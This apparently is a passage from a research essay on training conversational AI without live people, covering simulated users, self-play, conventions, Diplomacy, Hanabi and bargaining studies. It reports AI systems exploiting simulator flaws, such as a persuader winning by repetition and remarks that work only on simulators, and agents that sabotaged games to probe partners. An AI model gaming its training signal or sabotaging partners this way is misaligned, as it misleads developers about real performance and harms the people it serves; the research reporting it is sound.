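A log goes out of date when people change, as when donors learn to recognise a sales trick. It also becomes less informative as the system improves, because the system starts to say things that the people in the log never heard. Wei and colleagues deal with both problems by regularly picking out live conversations that went badly, asking experts to review them and retraining the model. Jin's team expects a system that learns continually from its users to do much better than one trained on a fixed log,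 but their experiments didn't test this.

A system may need to refresh its log only a few times. In the coin-toss example, if the system goes straight from choosing the first remark half the time to choosing it 90% of the time, a million logged conversations are worth only 50. If it instead moves to 60%, 70%, 80% and then 90%, collecting a new log at each of the first three steps, a million conversations are worth at least 297,000 at every step. Real conversations offer far more than two remarks per turn, so the system may need to take smaller steps, although one that generalises well could take larger ones.

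Developers can also make each log more useful by varying the system's remarks at random and recording the probability of each remark. This removes the confounding in the discount example and does little harm if all the options are reasonable.

None of this shortens the wait for outcomes. If the outcome is whether donors are still giving a year later, collecting three new logs one after another takes three years.

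## Training against simulated people

Recorded conversations don't show how people would reply to a remark that nobody has made. A simulated user can generate these replies in seconds, as often as a developer likes, but they are guesses about what a person would say. If the guesses are good enough to learn from, premise 2 is false for any skill a system can practise this way.

### How a simulated user works

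The easiest way to simulate a user is to tell an ordinary language model to play one. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, gave a model a goal, such as getting a text rewritten concisely, and told it to avoid being too detailed. They also tried two refinements, one that began each conversation with a real person's opening message and one that added a persona, such as an impatient user who expects quick, to-the-point answers.

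The fourth simulator used the same underlying model, but fine-tuned (trained further) on real users' messages from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations. It learned to write similar messages for a given goal.

To train an assistant, Suh and colleagues had it talk with a simulator for up to five exchanges. Two other language models then scored the conversation from 0 to 10. They could see the user's goal, but the assistant had to work it out from the messages. Training of this kind compares several attempts at the same task:

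advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score of all the attempts

If four attempts at a conversation score 5, 6, 6 and 9, the average is 6.5, and the last attempt has an advantage of 2.5. Training makes the replies in that attempt more likely and the replies in the other three less likely.

The simulator determines which situations the assistant encounters in training. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. If the simulator always answers clearly and politely, the assistant never practises handling this behaviour, and it may face the same distribution shift as a fundraiser who has only read about successful calls.

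### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how far simulators differ from people. They used τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model normally plays a customer of an airline or online shop. An AI agent looks up the customer's records and makes changes, and a program checks the result. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 of these tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent in both cases.

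They summarised the comparison in a User-Sim Index, which averages six scores out of 100:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + outcomes + ratings) / 6

The first four scores cover how users write, how much information they give and when, how they ask for or express certainty, and how they react when things go wrong. Each averages several measurements of behaviour, which Zhou and colleagues compare using

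match = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of the two values)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a match of about 48. 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a match of about 7. The outcomes score depends on whether the agent succeeded equally often with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The ratings score depends on how closely a model's ratings of the agent matched people's.

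The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with one another in the same way, people scored 92.7.

The simulated customers were too cooperative and forthcoming. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and a postcode, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, wrote full sentences, confirmed the details, thanked the agent and finished in three. Simulators also varied their style less than people did and were less likely to accuse the agent of anything. GPT-4o changed its request or suggested an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, depending on the simulator.

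Simulators also gave overly favorable ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a question with only three possible answers. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task completion. An assistant trained on such ratings could become less pleasant to interact with without losing any reward.

The program that checks the final records was no substitute for people's opinions. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it passed.

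More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except among OpenAI's. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Greater capability may not reliably help because developers train models to be clear, complete and patient, which customers often aren't. The tests covered OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, Anthropic's from Claude 3 to Claude 4.5, and Google's from Gemini 2.0 to 3.1, so they don't show whether later generations do better.

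Instructing a model to avoid these faults didn't fix them. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as real people are, but it expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as they did. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The participants were pretending to be customers, so the comparison may leave out some of what real customers do. Someone whose own flight has been cancelled may be much angrier than someone reading about one on a card.

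A simulator with a low index can still be useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people no more than the rates for different groups of people differed from each other. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) measures separately whether a simulator sounds human and whether agents get the same results with it as with people, and finds that the two measures rank simulators differently. For premise 2, the more important question is whether an assistant that has practised with a simulator does better with real people.

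### Changing only the practice partner

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one assistant in the same way, with the same judges, and changed only the simulator. Then 283 people each asked for help with a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred at each turn, for at least five turns.

The assistant trained with the simplest role-player won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained version, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% against the untrained version and 57% against the assistant trained with the role-player.

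The role-player's failure would have been easy to miss. Suh and colleagues also had the judges score each assistant out of 100 in conversations with different simulators:

| Practice partner during training | Score with the simplest role-player | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | Score with an unfamiliar fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Simplest role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
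| Role-player with a persona | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The second assistant's score rose by 20 points when it was tested with its practice partner, but real people didn't prefer it to the untrained version. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did well with every partner, including one built from later conversations between people and other chatbots, so it hadn't just learned the habits of one simulator.

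The difference was clearer in longer conversations. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, both kinds of assistant did worse in later turns, but those trained with a role-player declined faster, as the theory of compounding errors predicts.

Using a larger model helped only the fine-tuned simulator. Suh and colleagues measured this with WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests with checklists for judging the replies. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) beat the untrained assistant 68%, 68% and 75% of the time. For role-players with personas, moving to newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters made no significant difference. A larger model can learn more from real users' messages, but without them it may only write more fluently while remaining just as unrealistic.

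The assistant in the user study had only 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. A larger assistant may already cope with vague or irritable users and gain less from practising with simulated ones. The study also didn't train a copy of the assistant with live people, so it doesn't show how much of the possible improvement the fine-tuned simulator provided. Participants were choosing text they liked, and learning to write such text from written records is easier than learning to persuade someone to give money.

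### A questioning skill that carried over to people

A plain role-player can still be enough for some skills. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant to ask useful questions before producing an image. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had a model write a short request from the rest. A language model played the user. It could see the full description and was told to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description.

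In tests with simulated users who answered every question, training raised that share from 28% to 78%. Training made no difference when the assistant couldn't ask anything, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions rather than make better guesses.

The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph and tried to get the assistant to recreate it, answering as many of its questions as they liked. Conversation with the trained assistant improved the image's similarity to the photograph by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With the trained assistant, participants also answered fewer questions, 2.8 instead of 4.9, and finished about a minute and a half sooner, but the questions were longer, so each took more effort to read and answer.

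This is good evidence against the strict version of premise 2 for one human-facing skill, getting information from people. The assistant improved at it without practising on a person, and its training data included no recorded conversations.

It probably worked because the simulated user had little to imitate. Someone who can see a red car will usually say it's red, whatever their mood. The reward was also a count of facts rather than a model's opinion of the conversation. By contrast, a simulator can't look up a donor's decision in a description.

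The simulation was less successful where it had to imitate human motives. In another version of the training, simulated users ran out of patience at a random point. Practising with them gave no clear advantage, even in tests with other impatient simulated users. Real people stopped sooner with the better assistant, which this simple model of impatience couldn't reproduce. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that use software tools. Practising with less helpful simulated users didn't by itself make the agents better at serving such users.

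### Predicting what people will think and do

A simulator used to train a persuader has to predict which arguments change people's minds. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. Each model played the poster and separately judged the replies in 3,016 pairs, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.5 agreed with the real posters most often.

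Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, since the same argument may convince one person and not another. But the models also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas real posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced something new. The models' judgments were much closer to one another than to people's, so averaging several of them wouldn't remove this error.

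An AI trained against simulated people can learn to exploit such errors. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* includes a deliberately bad persuader that repeats "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" every turn. It ranked first of six persuaders against one kind of role-player and second against another, although the other five were advanced language models. In one case, repetition moved a simulated person's belief by 89 percentage points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. An AI trained with these role-players could learn to persuade by repetition.

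The same researchers built a simulator that keeps numerical estimates of several related beliefs and adjusts them after each argument. The repetitive persuader ranked last against this simulator. The researchers haven't yet tested whether a persuader trained with it would do better with real people.

Models are better at predicting what particular people think. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and also gave them surveys. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to predict each person's answers to other survey questions. It was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the most common answer. When people were asked again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

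The interviews didn't help the model predict decisions about money. In games where participants could share, trust or cooperate for real payments, it predicted individual choices no better than assuming everyone would make the average choice. Its choices were too close to those of someone trying to maximise earnings. This is worrying for training negotiators or fundraisers, whose skills depend on such decisions.

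Claude Opus 5.5 also exaggerated how much people's responses would change in five psychology experiments, typically by a factor of about five. Exaggeration alone might do little harm in training, which only requires identifying the better reply. The model ranked the five effects almost correctly, but they ranged from nearly zero to large, which made them much easier to rank than a dozen versions of the same fundraising appeal.

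Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got weaker results from 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They gave their models each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629, these "digital twins" scored 0.748, and the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734. The average correlation between people's responses and their twins' was only 0.20. The two studies measure accuracy differently. Many of Park and colleagues' questions were also close to subjects people had discussed in their interviews, while Peng and colleagues' studies ranged from creativity to luxury shopping.

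Training may not require accurate copies of individuals. An AI fundraiser could practise on a thousand fictional donors, as long as their reactions varied as much as those of a thousand real donors. But both studies found that simulated people varied less than real people.

Data from people seems to help here, as it did with simulated users. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model on other participants' interviews and answers, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Claude Opus 5.5's. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes an earlier system, SOCRATES, which learned from people's responses in experiments. SOCRATES matched the range of responses in unfamiliar studies 26% better than the model it started from. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that a statistical model of real survey responses did as well as the best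 of 47 language models, and that in most product lines the newest model scored lower than its predecessor.

### How often a simulator needs real people

These results suggest that an assistant can learn from human data indirectly, through a simulator. Suh and colleagues' best assistant never talked with a person during training. It learned from a simulator that had been trained on people's conversations with older chatbots in 2023 and 2024. Live interaction may then be necessary mainly for checking the simulator against real people and correcting it.

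If the AI fundraiser needs twenty rounds of learning and waits a year for each outcome, it would take twenty years to learn from real donors alone. If each batch of real outcomes makes the simulator reliable enough for five rounds, the fundraiser needs only four batches, and the wait falls to four years. The simulator saves little time if donors decide at the end of a ten-minute call, because the total wait falls only from more than three hours to forty minutes.

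It is hard to predict how long a simulator will stay reliable. Like a conversation log, it goes out of date as the assistant improves, and the assistant may also discover remarks that work only on the simulator. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator on human conversations and then keeps it fixed while the agent learns, which is simple but corrects neither problem. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes.

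*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a way to make a simulator more realistic without collecting new conversations. The researchers train a second program, the detector, to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones, and they train the simulator to produce conversations that the detector classifies as real. If the detector never changes, the simulator can get better at passing this test while becoming less natural, so the researchers retrain the detector repeatedly. But because the real conversations come from an existing collection, the detector can help a simulator resemble the people in that collection but can't show how they would respond to something new.

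Checking for large errors requires few people. If about 20% of simulated customers buy, a developer can estimate the real rate to within three percentage points from

n = 1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.03² ≈ 680 conversations

All of these can happen at once. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend testing agents with simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

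Small improvements take many more real conversations to confirm than large ones. If the simulator predicts that a new opening will raise sales from 20% to 22%, confirming it still takes about 13,000 real conversations, as it would for a human salesperson. The simulator can reduce the number of ideas worth testing, but not the number of conversations each test needs. Calibration should therefore need few people while an assistant is making large improvements and many more when only small ones are left. This fits the milder claim that live interaction matters most for the last part of a skill.

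### Skills without human records

A developer can't fine-tune a simulator on conversations that nobody has recorded, and records of a different activity may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues' 31 simulators included UserLM-8B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on WildChat, the log that Suh and colleagues used. It scored 62.0 on the customer-service tasks, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o, and sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think that small specialised models struggle to follow complicated role-playing instructions. The training data may also be a reason, since how people ask a chatbot to edit an essay may reveal little about how they would argue over a refund. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* names the shortage of varied conversations with AI agents as an obstacle to simulating users for more complex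 tasks.

The lack of records matters less when the person's role is mainly to provide facts, as in the image experiment. For other skills, the first data has to come from live interaction. For example, nobody can learn from old records how employees would respond to an AI manager after six months, because hardly anyone has had one. A simulator built from records of human managers could be a starting point, but it might be wrong about the reactions that depend on the manager being an AI.

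For frequent, quick interactions, this is a temporary problem. A company could hold a thousand pilot calls in a day, fine-tune a simulator on them that night and have its AI practising the next morning. The problem is much harder to solve for rare, slow and confidential interactions. A start-up may raise money from investors only a few times in its life, and many important conversations happen in private. A developer could easily build a simulated investor, but with only six real funding rounds to compare it with, would have little idea whether it rejected founders for the right reasons.

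## Self-play, negotiation and human conventions

A developer with too few records to build a convincing simulated investor could instead have two copies of a negotiating system practise with each other. This method, called self-play, needs no recordings or people, and AlphaZero used it to master chess in hours. It will work as well for negotiation only if the tactics that succeed with a copy also succeed with a person.

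### Why a copy is a good enough opponent in chess

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is a simpler example. A player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. Two such players are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Let u(π, σ) be the first player's average winnings when she plays strategy π and her opponent plays σ. If π* and σ* form an equilibrium, then

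u(π*, σ) ≥ u(π*, σ*) for every σ

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least the equilibrium score on average, because the opponent can't gain by switching strategies and any points the opponent loses go to the player. A system that reaches an equilibrium by playing itself therefore has this guarantee against everyone, including people whose style it has never met. Every equilibrium strategy in such a game gives the same guarantee, as Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) explain in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, so it doesn't matter which one a training run finds.

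The guarantee covers only the average result, so the system may miss chances to beat a weak opponent by a larger margin. The guarantee also holds only if training has reached an equilibrium.

The argument does not hold for negotiation, because the two parties can gain or lose together. A partner who departs from the equilibrium strategy σ* may hurt both of them, so it matters a great deal which equilibrium the system has learned.

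### Matching a stranger's convention

Suppose a call between a fundraiser and a donor drops. The rule could be that whoever made the call rings back, or that the other person does. If the two people follow different rules, they both ring and find the line busy, or both wait. Each rule is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate that works only if both people follow it.

With k equally good conventions, two systems that train separately will each settle on one at random. The probability that they match is

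k × (1/k) × (1/k) = 1/k

If two systems trained separately through self-play each settle at random on one of ten equally good conventions, they match 10% of the time. Each gets a perfect score in training because it always matches its own copy, so further training does not push either to change. The chance of matching is the same when a system joins people who already have a convention. It falls if a task involves several conventions. With ten independent two-way choices, the chance of matching on all of them is about one in a thousand.

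Lerer and Peysakhovich saw this happen with ten simulated drivers crossing a grid. In some training runs the drivers settled on driving on the left, and in others on the right. Drivers did well with the partners they had trained with and worse with drivers who had learned to drive on the other side.

Lerer and Peysakhovich solved this problem with a small sample of what the existing drivers did in various situations. They trained the learners both to reach their goals and to agree with the sample. The sample was too small for a system to learn to drive by imitation alone, but it was enough for self-play to arrive at the same side of the road as the existing drivers. Identifying one convention out of k takes only log₂ k bits of information, so one revealing observation may be enough. The observation can also come from a recording, since the existing drivers don't have to react to the newcomer.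 Conventions are therefore a good reason to think that self-play needs data about people, but a weaker reason to think that it needs live interaction.

### Bargaining bots that people walked away from

Researchers at Facebook encountered both problems when they trained systems to bargain. In the game that Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) describe in *Deal or No Deal?*, two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and negotiate by chat over who gets what. The items are worth different amounts to the two players, and neither knows the other's values. A player can earn up to 10 points, but both get nothing if they fail to agree.

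Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiation dialogues between people and trained a system to imitate them. They then improved it with reinforcement learning against a copy of itself. When both copies were allowed to learn, they drifted away from human language. The scoring did not require English, so a garbled phrase could work as well as a sentence if both copies treated it as the same request. The researchers therefore froze one copy and trained the other to imitate human dialogues again after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

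Another version of the system planned ahead. Before each turn, it considered ten possible messages, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the best expected score.

| System | Score against the imitation model | Deals with the imitation model | Score against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
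| With planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The system with both improvements did best against the imitation model, but against people it scored slightly less than the imitation model did. Its deals with people were better, averaging 8.0 points instead of 6.2, but it made far fewer of them. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The imitation model usually gave in to this, whereas people often preferred to walk away with nothing. People were also frustrated when the system opened with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer.

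Detecting a fall in deals from 76.5% to 57.2% would take only about 90 games with people for each system, by the same formula as for the salesperson's two openings. A developer could then correct the practice partner so that it walks away as often as people do.

### Diplomacy with and without human games

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and reveal their orders at the same moment. An attack often needs support from another unit, and the support counts only if it exactly matches the attack. Players who hope to win therefore have to cooperate with people they may later betray. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal through their moves.

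Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a system called DORA entirely through self-play. In a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, DORA took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA's weaknesses beat it about 90% of the time, which shows that DORA hadn't reached an equilibrium. The human players didn't find those weaknesses, although they were allowed unlimited practice games.

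With seven players, an equal share of the points is 14.3%. A single DORA playing six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%. A lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%, so DORA wasn't simply a weak player. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA again from a different random start. Alone among six copies of the other version, one DORA scored 7.5% and the other 3.2%. The two systems, though trained by the same method, had apparently learned incompatible ways of playing, as in the example with k conventions.

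Starting from human play made a large difference. A version that began with human games and kept choosing from human-like moves during its practice scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, but 3.2% against six DORAs.

### Improving on people without leaving their conventions

Starting from human play doesn't guarantee that a system stays there, since self-play can gradually pull it away. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, dealt with this by charging the system for departing from what people do. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would choose move a, Q(a) the estimated value of the move, and π(a) the probability that the system chooses it. The system maximises

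average value − λ × (distance of π from τ)

where the distance is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the price of being different. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, give the resulting rule:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose people choose the first of two moves 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, but the first is worth 1 point and the second 2. With λ = 1, the two terms are 0.9 × e¹ ≈ 2.45 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the system chooses the moves about 77% and 23% of the time. It chooses the better move more often than people do, but still usually makes the move they prefer. With λ = 0.2, the terms are about 134 and 2,203, so it chooses the moves about 6% and 94% of the time.

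If two moves have the same value, the exponential terms cancel and π equals τ. Among k equally good conventions, the system therefore follows people's habits exactly, however small λ is. It departs from them only where it expects to gain something. A move that people never make has τ = 0, so the system never makes it either, which would rule out the garbled phrases seen in the bargaining game. Developers often use a similar penalty in post-training, so that a language model trained to maximize a reward keeps writing normal text.

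A game-playing model can stay close to human play without losing much strength. Pure imitation correctly predicted 53.2% of moves by chess players rated around 1,900, and adding a limited amount of looking ahead raised this to 54.3%. With some settings, in chess and Go, the model that looked ahead won more than 90% of games against the imitation model and also predicted human moves better. Good players look ahead too, so a model that only copies their habits misses part of how they play.

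Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built this rule into self-play. Their system, Diplodocus, models the other players as following human habits to varying degrees, while its own play can depart further from those habits. The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games, each with one AI and six people who didn't know which player was the AI.

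| System | Practice | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, less close to human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Against an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The averages are uncertain by three or four points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much less likely to be due to luck. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which system was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the AI they would most like to cooperate with.

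Diplodocus learned how people play Diplomacy from records of human games and improved through self-play, without practicing against people. For this game, at least, recorded games and computation were enough for a system to play as well as the experts whose cooperation it needed.

Later in 2022, Meta announced Cicero, which played the full version of Diplomacy, with private chat between players. Cicero learned to write messages from recorded human games and planned its moves with related methods. In 40 online games with people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero may have won more through its moves than its messages, which would make its results weaker evidence that an AI can learn to negotiate from recordings. Diplodocus had already come first in a tournament without sending any messages. Wichayaporn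 Wongkamjan and colleagues came to the same conclusion about Cicero in 2024 after running two dozen further games with people, in which it consistently outplayed its opponents but had difficulty persuading and deceiving them.

### Practising with many different partners

Some researchers have tried to do without human data. They reason that if self-play fails because a system gets used to one partner's habits, the system should practise with partners who have many different habits, or avoid forming arbitrary habits.

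In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a method of the second kind, called Other-Play. Their example is a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If both choose the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of the first nine or 0.9 for the tenth. A system trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, which earns 1 point with a copy of itself but an average of 1/9, or about 0.11, with a partner who settled on one of the nine at random. Other-Play trains the system as if a partner might have shuffled the labels on the nine identical levers. The tenth lever is then the only one both players can reliably choose, and it earns 0.9 with anyone who reasons the same way. The developer has to tell the system which options are interchangeable, which is easy for levers but hard for sentences.

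DJ Strouse and colleagues took the first approach in 2021 with Fictitious Co-Play. They trained a population of self-play agents from different random starts and saved copies at various stages of training, so the partners ranged from clumsy to skilled. A final agent then learned to work with all of them. They tested it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and must divide the work without getting in each other's way. With real people, it scored higher than either an ordinary self-play agent or one that had practised with an imitation of human players, and the participants preferred it.

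A random population of agents may still contain many near-copies. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) rewarded each new agent for working well with its own copy and badly with earlier agents. At first some agents cheated by testing their partners. An agent might put a plate in an odd place, then sabotage the game if its partner didn't respond as its own copy would. Sarkar and colleagues stopped this by mixing the two kinds of partner during practice, so that an agent could not reliably tell when sabotage would be rewarded.

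In a later test with 25 people, an agent that had learned eight conventions scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.08 for self-play and 3.25 for an expert human partner. It clearly outperformed self-play, but its lead over the human expert was only just statistically significant.

Surprisingly, 20 of the 25 people played most like the first of the eight conventions, which was the one self-play had found. The self-play agent therefore had roughly the right convention for most people, but it still worked badly with them. Distribution shift was probably part of the problem. No participant followed any convention perfectly, and an agent trained only with a perfect copy of itself hasn't learned how to respond when its partner comes round the counter the wrong way. Training with diverse partners can teach a system to cope with such departures, even if none of those partners resembles a person.

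Practising with diverse partners works best where a program can generate the conventions that people actually use. A small kitchen has only a few sensible ways to divide the work, so a program can generate them. But English is one of an enormous number of possible languages, and a system could practise with partners speaking a thousand invented ones without getting any closer to understanding a donor who speaks English.

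### How little human data Hanabi allows

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They have a limited number of hints to tell each other about the cards' colours and numbers, and the team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Experienced players rely on conventions to infer much more from a hint than its literal meaning, so two good players with different conventions can score very badly together.

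Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a public contest to find out how well a system can work with human-like partners when human data is scarce. They had about 148,000 games from a website for Hanabi players but released only 3,079 of them, about 2%. They used the full collection to build the test partners, which imitate people and then improve through self-play while staying close to human play. Contestants can play 1,000 games with these partners, once, and have to register beforehand. The first results for two players were:

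| Method | Human games available for training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.0 |
| Practice with an imitation model | 1,858 | 19.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.2 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.1 |
| Practice with an imitation model, full data | About 101,000 | 22.6 |

Off-Belief Learning did best under the contest's limits. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's earlier moves as if the partner had no private conventions, so the agent relies on each hint's literal meaning. Without seeing any human games, it came within 1.6 points of a method that had access to the whole archive. Fictitious Co-Play did much worse here than in Overcooked, so training with a varied population doesn't seem to be enough in a game with hidden cards and richer signals.

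The small sample of 1,858 human games was of limited use, possibly because of weaknesses in the methods rather than in the data. A person who watched that many games would probably learn the conventions long before the end.

The test partners were programs that made the same move as the real player 63% of the time in two-player games, and they may share quirks with agents that train in a similar way. All the games came from players who follow one website's conventions. Hu and colleagues' earlier experiments with real people ease the concern about using programs as partners. Their agent, which combined human records with the rule for staying close to human play, outperformed human experts when it played with strangers of varying skill.

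Dizdarević and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025, with no training on Hanabi. In two-player games it averaged 5.4 points. Adding a written description of the players' conventions to its instructions, with no other change, raised the average to 9.9, which is still poor. In three-player games it scored about 14 with or without the description, slightly ahead of every other method without access to the full archive. The researchers ran only 100 games in each case, and newer models may do much better.

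### Language models that practise bargaining

Language models start with the advantage that Diplodocus got from records of human games, because pretraining teaches them English and a good deal of bargaining etiquette. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, 2024) used the game with books, hats and balls again to test whether this advantage would make self-play safer. Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average scores, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process up to ten times. They also changed the scoring to create a cooperative version, in which both players earned the sum of their points, and a strictly competitive one.

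The researchers then had people play 1,175 games with the models. The models' average score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 in the original game and from 4.6 to 11.6 in the cooperative version. The models kept writing English that people could understand, even though the researchers didn't mix any human dialogues into the training. Ten rounds may have been too few for the language to drift, and scores with people in the cooperative game had begun to fall before the tenth.

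However, the models had mostly learned to finish the game. Before training, GPT-3.5 invented items, contradicted itself and reached a deal with people in only 13.3% of the original games. After training, it reached a deal in 76.5%. Among the games with people that ended in a deal, scores didn't rise with training. Even after training, in about half of the model's games with people, a different deal, or any deal where none was reached, could have made one player better off without hurting the other.

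This matters more for recent models, which rarely need practice to follow simple rules. GPT-4, with no training on the game, averaged 4.3 points against a copy of itself, compared with 0.4 for GPT-3.5. Self-play had taught rule-following, but not the strategy that recent models might still lack.

Training on human games was also much quicker than self-play. Training GPT-3.5 on 300 games between people raised its score with people from 0.7 to 4.8, about as much as ten rounds of self-play did. Two further rounds of self-play then raised it to 5.7. A developer with even a few hundred recorded games would probably do best to train on them first and use self-play afterwards.

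Self-play failed in the strictly competitive version, the only one where it should work in theory. The models got better at reaching agreements with their copies but didn't improve against GPT-4, and the best of them regularly failed to reach a deal with people. The theory applies to training that reaches an equilibrium, and ten rounds of imitating above-average games don't get close to one. Talking also doesn't help in a strictly competitive game, because neither player has a reason to believe the other.

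In all three versions, the game's rules determined the score. Liao and colleagues expect that real negotiations would need a learned evaluator instead, which would have to predict what a real person would have accepted.

### What wins a negotiation between AI agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that shows which behavior succeeds when AI agents negotiate with one another. In February 2025, researchers at MIT invited people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators, which then held 180,098 negotiations with each other. In the final round, the agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

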